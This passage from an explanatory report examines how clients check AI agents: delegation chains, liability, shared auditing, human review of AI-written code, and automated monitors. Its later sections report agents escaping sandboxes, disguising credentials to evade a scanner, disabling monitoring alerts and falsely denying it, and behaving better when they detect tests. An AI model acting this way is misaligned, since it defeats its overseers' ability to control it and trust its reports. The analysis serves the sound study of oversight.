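The client also has to decide who, if anyone, checks the work. It can do this itself, ask a third agent, or leave it to the vetter. Leaving it to the vetter uses few resources and may catch honest errors, but a vetter that took a commission is unlikely to report itself.

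When nobody can prescribe the steps, a client can still restrict what the agent is able to do and prepare for failure. These measures correspond to Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between control that prevents violations and control that limits the damage afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues base the choice largely on whether the client can undo the action. If a draft email is bad, the system can give the job to another agent. For an action such as deleting a database or making a trade, they want stricter limits on authority beforehand, and an immediate stop or a human decision if something goes wrong.

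Their preventive controls include caps on the value of transactions and permissions that expire with the task. A contract can also limit damage by naming a backup agent that takes over automatically when the first misses a deadline. They also propose that the trustee deposit a stake, which it loses if it fails to deliver. The stake both deters the trustee from failing and can compensate the client. In the earlier inspection game, where a vetting firm gained 2 from an unseen bribe and lost 8 if exposed, a stake of 10 would raise the penalty to 18. A buyer committed to a fixed check rate could then deter the firm by checking slightly more than 10 percent of jobs instead of 20.

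### When the trustee delegates too

A vetting program may pass part of its job to another program, which may pass it on again. If a task goes through five agents and each does its part properly with probability 0.98, the probability that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. With twenty agents, the probability falls to 0.67. For five agents to be as reliable together as one agent at 0.98, each would have to do its part properly with probability 0.996.

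These figures hold only if the links fail independently. If all five agents run on the same language model, one misleading document may fool them all. The chain then fails on fewer tasks than calculated, but the agents are less likely to notice each other's mistakes, and the same document will fool every other chain built on that model.

A buyer that has carefully chosen one vetter may not know that a chain exists, and may be depending on four agents it doesn't know. *Why isn't trust transitive?* argues against accepting arrangements in which one agent can add to another's trust assumptions without the other's consent.

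Chains of delegation also make success records misleading. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) gives an example in which agent A can hire B or C. B passes the work to D or E, while C always passes it to F. Suppose E succeeds 90 percent of the time, F 70 percent and D 50 percent (figures invented for illustration). If B tries D first and the job fails, while C's job succeeds, A will prefer C and may never find out about E. A would do better to keep records of the agents that carry out the work, and to judge B by the best agent it can pass the work to.

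Oren tested this idea on four standard methods for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown success rates, all of which must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. With Thompson sampling, the trustor draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent, based on its record, and picks the agent with the highest rate. In simulated networks of 10, 20 and 50 agents, Thompson sampling did better when it took account of the whole chain, while UCB, which favours options the trustor knows little about, did worse, apparently because the extra routes led it to explore too much. In networks that offered few choices, looking down the chain made almost no difference. Afanador, Baptista and Oren, in *An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation*, also report that existing trust-based methods cope less well with chains.

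In Oren's simulations, every agent can see the whole network, but he notes that real intermediaries may claim the credit for a success without naming the agent that did the work, and blame a subcontractor for a failure. An earlier paper by Burnett and Oren, which he summarises, examines how to divide rewards and punishments by agents' positions in the chain. No simple division works well. If the buyer lowers only the first agent's score, that agent has a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully, but the buyer learns nothing about the others. If the buyer lowers all the scores equally, an agent that does its own part properly 98 percent of the time but always works in chains of five will have a record of about 0.90. It would fail a threshold of 0.94 because of other agents' mistakes.

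#### Checking every link or only the result

Suppose an unnoticed fault anywhere in the five-link chain costs the buyer 100. A check of either a single link or the final result costs 1 and catches 90 percent of the faults it could reveal. The buyer can fix any fault it finds at no extra cost.

| What the buyer checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
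| Every link | 5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| The result, if every fault shows in it | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The result, if half of all faults show in it | 1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Checking only the result takes much less effort if every fault is visible there. With these figures, it is still the better choice if more than about 53 percent of faults show up in the result.

A defection is hard to detect from the result when the result would probably have been right anyway. Suppose 98 percent of suppliers are sound and a vetter approves all of them without checking. It will be right 98 percent of the time and has a 36 percent chance of making no mistakes on 50 suppliers. A buyer that judges the vetter by how the suppliers turn out may need months to become suspicious. The buyer can catch the vetter on the first check by asking for evidence that it looked up a certificate.

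Other defections don't show in the result. A vetter can sell the client's supplier list and still write perfect reports. Tomašev and colleagues warn of agents that complete a programming task but hide a backdoor in the code, a weakness that somebody can use later. Even when a fault shows, the final result may not reveal which agent in the chain caused it, and checking that result comes too late if an agent in the middle of the chain has already sent the money.

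They therefore recommend checking the process as well as the outcome when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. This requires access to the trustee's intermediate work, which may be confidential. An agent can address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that it ran a specified computation correctly without revealing the data. But a vetter could prove that it ran the agreed program on a supplier's file even if the file contained a forged certificate. If the trustee is a language model, the buyer may be able to read its written reasoning, but Tomašev and colleagues caution that this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

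They also suggest dividing a task until the client can verify every part. Smaller parts are easier to check, but there are more of them. If the client splits five parts into ten and this raises the reliability of each from 0.98 to 0.99, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is still about 0.90. Dividing the task further helps only if it improves each part by more than that or reduces the work of checking.

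#### Who answers for a subcontractor

The buyer may have no contract with the agents further down the chain and no access to their work. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, each agent checks the one it hired and signs a report on it. If A hires B and B hires C, A checks B's own work and then checks whether B properly verified C's. If C's failure harms A, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

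B's signature proves that the report came from B, but not that B checked C's work. A also needs B to have a reason to check. Suppose C fails 2 percent of the time, a failure costs A 100, and B can catch every failure with a check that costs 1. The check saves A an average of 2, so A wants B to do it. B will do it only if it would otherwise owe A at least 50 for each failure. If A can trace only half of the failures back to B, that amount has to be at least 100. An agent that owns nothing can't pay either amount, which is another reason to require a stake.

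In long chains, claims of this kind may never reach the agent responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human client for new authorization. Each agent should also pass on only the permissions the next one needs, so that a dishonest agent at the end of the chain can't use all the buyer's accounts. Their paper contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often agents would stop or whether busy clients would read the requests before approving them.

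*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper that also reports no experiments, separates roles that are easily confused in a chain of agents. The principal is the person or organisation that an agent ultimately acts for, under a mandate that the principal can revoke. The delegator is whoever assigned the task, and the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. In a chain of five, the last agent may take its instructions from the fourth and run on a stranger's computers while acting for a buyer that has never heard of it. If the buyer revokes the mandate, the agent loses its authority but may go on working until it learns of the change or its owner stops it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, adds that an agent's authority is unclear if nobody can reconstruct the chain back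 to the principal.

### Sharing the work of checking

Trustors can save effort by sharing what they find. Suppose ten buyers use the same vetting firm, each has one job per round, and each checks 2 percent of its jobs at random. If the firm defects on every job, the chance that at least one buyer catches it in a given round is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If the buyers don't share their findings, each needs 50 rounds on average to catch the firm, and together they suffer about 500 defections. If they do share and all leave as soon as one of them catches it, they need about five and a half rounds on average and suffer about 55 defections.

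Sharing raises the penalty for cheating, but the chance of catching a firm that cheats only one of the ten buyers is still 2 percent per round. In the inspection game, an exposed firm lost 8, mostly in future work from one buyer. If it loses the work of all ten, the penalty is 80, and a check rate of about 2.4 percent is enough to deter a single bribe, compared with 20 percent when the buyer was alone. Deterring the firm from cheating all ten at once takes slightly more, about 2.8 percent, because it can lose its reputation only once however many buyers it cheats. Buyers who each check 2 percent of the time would catch the firm fairly soon but would not deter it.

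Each buyer pays for its own checks, but all ten buyers benefit from them. Suppose that one firm in a hundred is dishonest, that a check costs 1, and that exposing a dishonest firm saves each buyer 20. Checking an unknown firm is then worth only 0.2 to the buyer that does it, so no buyer acting for itself would pay for the check, even though it is worth 2 to the group.

Buyers are still tempted to leave checking to others when the stakes are higher. If exposure saved each buyer 500, a check would be worth 5 to any one of them. A lone buyer would certainly make it, but in a group one check is enough for everybody, so each would prefer another to pay. In the equilibrium where all buyers behave alike, two buyers would each check with probability 0.8, leaving a 4 percent chance that neither does. With ten buyers, each would check with a probability of only about 0.16, and the group would be less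 safe because the chance that nobody checks rises to about 17 percent.

Competition can also reduce checking. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to skip expensive safety checks to undercut rivals on price or speed, and propose compulsory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions. Buyers could also pay a common auditor, or draw lots to decide who does each check, though they would still have to make sure that the chosen buyer actually did it. Tomašev and colleagues mention schemes in which several agents judge a result and those who agree with the majority are rewarded. But if 98 percent of results are good, an agent can collect nearly all the rewards by approving everything without looking. The organisers could expose such an agent by including a few results they know to be bad.

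A shared record also has to withstand attempts to corrupt it. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), an experimental draft, specifies how agents could compute trust from a ledger of their dealings with one another. If nobody can alter the ledger, an agent can't delete its failures, but two accomplices can still record invented successes. One owner can also create many agents that praise each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. False accusations also do more damage when the record is shared, because a rival could drive away ten of an honest firm's clients instead of one. Tomašev and colleagues propose that anyone who challenges a result should stake money on the claim, with a panel to settle disputes.

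The record is a much weaker deterrent if a firm can come back under another name. If the exposed vetting firm could re-register and win back its clients at a total cost of 5, the penalty would drop from 80 to 5, and the check rate needed to deter a single bribe would rise from 2.4 percent to about 29 percent. Buyers can make a new name less attractive by monitoring newcomers closely or asking them for a larger stake, but these measures also burden honest newcomers.

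## How much are today's AI agents checked, by people and by each other?

Most of the evidence on how closely people check AI agents comes from programming. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code on its user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch on automatic approval.

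Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' oversight of agents changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

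Anthropic concludes that experienced users who approve fewer steps haven't necessarily given up oversight. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval on, she has to watch the work and interrupt to stop a bad step.

However, the interruption rate is weak evidence of how much people watch their agents. It shows that somebody was paying attention in 9 percent of turns, but not whether anyone was watching in the other 91 percent. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to supply missing technical details or because the agent is slow. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. They must have averaged about five sessions a day, since the figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025.

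An interruption can also come too late. Approval happens before the agent acts, but a user who is only watching may notice a deletion after the data is gone. This matters less if most actions are reversible, and Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from business customers and other developers as irreversible.

In the same sample, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step takes more work as the number of steps grows, so people may check complex work less without trusting the agent more. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

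The agent can also ask to be checked. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps prevent errors that the agent suspects it is about to make, but it doesn't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong or deliberately hiding something.

Even an approval may involve little checking. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of the requests they see, and over time many stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many have stopped, because a careful user with a good agent would also accept most requests. To find out, someone would have to count how many harmful requests users accept.

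### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Companies usually have a second check, in which a colleague reviews a programmer's set of changes, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

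| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer at the company rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The researchers attribute only part of the rise to AI, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Total pull requests rose further, to 3.1 times the earlier number, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

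The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that careful reading did not double. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. In April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier, and about 99 of them had no human review. The number without review rose about ninefold because the review rate fell by 21 percentage points while the number of pull requests roughly tripled.

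The company didn't necessarily come to trust AI more than people. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests also took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to completion. A shortage of reviewers' time, which makes each check more of a burden, explains this better than growing trust in AI does.

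He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality, and say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The share of pull requests that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, moving from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault. If less review raised the number of faulty changes from 4 to 6 in 100, and lowered the share of faults that people notice from half to a third, the company would still reverse 2 changes in 100.

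The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people whose work gets little review account for most of it.

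Review is rarer still in open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little standing in a project got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If projects relaxed checks as a contributor's record grew, core members would get the lighter scrutiny.

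Developers may have read every line of some of this AI-written code before submitting it. Review statistics count only checks by a second person, so they measure how much colleagues rely on the developer, not whether the developer relies on the agent.

### Models that can pay to check a teammate

If people can't read everything, agents will have to check each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested how agents spend a limited budget for checking. Four agents must submit a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For each of the other parts, an agent can use a teammate's answer without seeing the puzzle, or pay one of its four coins to see the puzzle and solve it itself. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game kills an agent at random. Agents that escape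 keep their remaining coins.

Three of the agents ran on the language model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when its answers would be wrong. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted teammate was wrong.

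| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4-mini cut them by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all. When the teammate made a single error in the first game, most of the four checked more than they did with a perfect teammate. Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game in both cases, an exception that Chen's summary omits. It checked more, 2.9 times per game, when the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice.

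These totals include checks on every teammate, and most of the drop had little to do with the scripted agent. Multiplying Chen's averages together gives a drop in GPT-5.1's checks of the scripted agent from about 0.2 to 0.06 per game. The rest of its total drop of 2.4 checks came from checking the other copies of itself less. Better coordination may also explain some of the drop. One Opus agent wrote that everyone was now escaping in a single round, and a shorter game leaves fewer chances to check.

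Models also differed in which teammates they checked after an error. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at the teammate that had been wrong. After one early error, Opus and Sonnet spread their checks across the team much as before, including to agents that had made no mistakes.

Trust partly returned, which it never does in the evolutionary models. How fast it returned depended on when the errors occurred. After two errors in consecutive games, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the agent that made them. When the two errors came in games one and five, it aimed only 24 percent at that agent. An agent that only counted errors would treat the two cases alike, and one that gave recent errors more weight would be more suspicious in the second.

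Some lasting suspicion makes sense with these payoffs. An agent with four coins that is about to submit the password would lose all four if a teammate's answer is wrong, while checking the answer costs one. Ignoring the danger of delay, the agent should check if it thinks the chance of a wrong answer is above one in four. If it estimates reliability as (successes + 1) / (games + 2), a teammate that fails once has to succeed five times before the estimate reaches the 75 percent needed to skip the check.

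GPT-5.1 won the most coins in every condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash won the fewest. Of the Flash agents that died, 99 percent died because nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that compulsory maximum checking isn't a safe policy. That holds where hesitation is dangerous, as it is under this game's rules. But if waiting were harmless and a wrong password killed the whole team, the heavy checkers might have done best.

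The sample was also small, with five runs for each model in the always-reliable condition and ten in each of the others. The scripted teammate had nothing to gain from its errors and did not wait for its partners to relax, so the experiment is weak evidence of how these models would fare against an agent that builds trust to exploit it. GPT-5.1's rate of 0.06 means it checked that teammate about once in 17 games. In the escape room, a wrong answer becomes apparent when somebody dies, but an agent that checked this rarely in another job might not find a hidden defection for a long time.

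### Taking other agents at their word

In Chen's game, an agent had to earn a reputation, but designers can also simply tell an agent whom to trust. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) gave artificial actors in a simulated world the same false statement from an outside source and varied only whether they were told to trust that source. Actors told to trust it performed roughly 900 futile acts per run because of the falsehood, while those told to distrust it performed none. A separate authority kept the simulation's record of what had really happened, and the falsehood never entered that record.

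The result shows how much damage one misplaced setting can do, though the distrusting actors had an easy test. The experiment was also meant to compare the groups on true statements, but the model assigned to supply them declined in 262 of 266 attempts and sent malformed replies in the other four. The experiment therefore can't show how much useful information the distrusting actors would have rejected.

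*PCM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that asks a payments agent to refund $120. A digital signature proves who sent the request, but not that the sender's claim is true. The paper proposes that agents act through a separate service they can't control, which records what took place. The payments agent could then look for a record of the event instead of relying on the other agent's account.

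An agent can also reach a false belief when everything it reads is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that receive separate true facts, infer a connection between them and treat it as established. It cites a Claude agent that mistook a real company for part of an authorised security exercise, because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and the company's systems could be reached from the exercise network. If such an agent puts its inference into a summary, other agents may repeat it in good faith. Checking each original fact would not reveal the error, so a checker has to check what evidence supports the connection.

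Checks between agents can help even when they miss many failures. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) modeled a market where agents advertise their own abilities. Quality fell far more slowly along a chain of agents when a check at each step caught half of the failures than when agents trusted each other without checking. The paper also warns that language models are unevenly reliable judges of other models' work, so a buyer can't assume that a check will catch half of the failures.

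### What a clean record leaves out

James's gap between monitored and unmonitored work also appears in tests of language models, if the model detects that it is in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported in September 2025 that models' written reasoning sometimes includes a statement that they may be in a test, and that models take fewer covert actions when it does.

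An invented example shows how much this could distort a model's record. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests. In 1,000 tests, it fails to recognise 100 and has a 37 percent chance of behaving perfectly in all of them. If its users then give it 100,000 real jobs, it will misbehave in about 1,000. If it had recognised none of the tests, a perfect record would have been almost impossible. Making tests harder to recognise helps more than running more of the same kind.

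A clean record can mislead even if the model never notices a test, because the tests may not resemble the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. In the first half of 2026, the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that the existing tests had not revealed.

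In one case, the model's instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task's public rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time was likely to miss their combined effect.

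The comparison between a scheming AI and the trust-based defector fits the second case poorly, because the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. It seems to have been pursuing its assigned task by means nobody had allowed. Anthropic's engineers call this overeager behaviour and distinguish it from honest mistakes, hijacking by planted instructions and a model pursuing goals of its own. A trustor needs to restrain an overeager agent as much as a dishonest one, but may not detect it by searching for concealed motives.

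### Trust withdrawn and partly restored

OpenAI stopped using the model internally and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added an automated monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

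OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

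The replay is useful evidence about failures the company already knew of. Its relevance to new kinds of failure is less certain, because the company built the safeguards in response to the replayed incidents. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, so a run without an incident could mean either that the model behaved better or that the situation differed.

The training could raise what Castelfranchi and Falcone call strict trust, meaning trust in the model itself. The monitor could raise only global trust, which also covers the controls. OpenAI had to be more willing to rely on the model with its monitor than it had been to rely on the model with the old safeguards, but it didn't have to be willing to leave the model unmonitored.

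Later events showed that such a decision is provisional. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in September OpenAI halted development of its models for the second time in three months. The first halt came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

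### How cheap monitors change the trade-off

An automated monitor can check every action for a small fraction of the cost of a person's attention. In James's example, cutting the cost of a check from 8 to 1 raises the threshold for trusting a firm from 74 to about 91 percent. With cheaper monitoring, a trustor therefore has reason to check agents it used to leave alone. The trustor may also delegate far more, since it can now monitor tasks that were too risky to hand over unwatched.

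Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person who approves actions with a monitor, which is another language model. The agent can read files and edit the project's own code without a check, but the monitor examines every action with more potential for harm. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

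Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the overeager ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions and missed 17 percent of the overeager ones. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were harmful (an invented figure), the monitor would perform as follows.

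| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| First stage only | About 850 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | About 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more harmful action. On these numbers, it is worth having if a harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. That is probably true of losing an afternoon's work, but it may not be true of losing a customer database. Anthropic says the system shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

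The miss rate is also uncertain, because a result from only 52 cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely. But he pointed out in August 2026 that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases, and he worries more about instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads.

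In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The designers hide the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to allow an action. The monitor performed worse when it could also read what the agent had written and its tool results.

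A blocked agent can try again. If the monitor had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each harmful attempt, an agent that kept trying would have about a 43 percent chance of getting one through before its third refusal. Anthropic's system tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a person.

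People therefore still do some of the checking, but they start from the alerts. OpenAI's wider monitoring works the same way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models then read its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents decide whether a case needs a person. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. The actual break-in came more than 30 hours later.

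A live case is better evidence than a replay, because nobody could tune the monitoring system to it in advance. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The monitors therefore limited the damage but did not prevent the breach.

### Checking the monitor

A lack of alerts can mean that an agent is behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working. Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened or switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that one agent turned off an automatic alert and that, a few days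 later, another removed a monitoring system and told staff that it had not.

OpenAI said that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. This could be the same misjudgement of consent that Anthropic found in its monitor. The false report is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Whatever the cause, a client that relied on the absence of alerts would have become more confident at the wrong time.

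METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. Training had by then resumed, on 1 October, after the company cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out.

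A trustor that relies on a monitor has to decide how often to check the monitor, just as it had to decide how often to check the agent. Checking the monitor is easier in one respect, because the trustor learns something about every action the monitor covers from a single test. Suppose an operator sends a known harmful action through the system every hour, and a working monitor catches 83 percent of these actions. It would miss three in a row only about once in 200 times, so three misses in a row would be strong evidence that a person or an agent had switched it off.

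Such tests show whether the monitor is running, but not whether it would recognise kinds of misconduct the operator hasn't thought of. They also fail if the agents can tell a planted action from a real one, or can edit the log that records the result. The operator therefore has to prevent the agents from accessing the monitor's settings and records, which is hard when those agents write and maintain the company's code.
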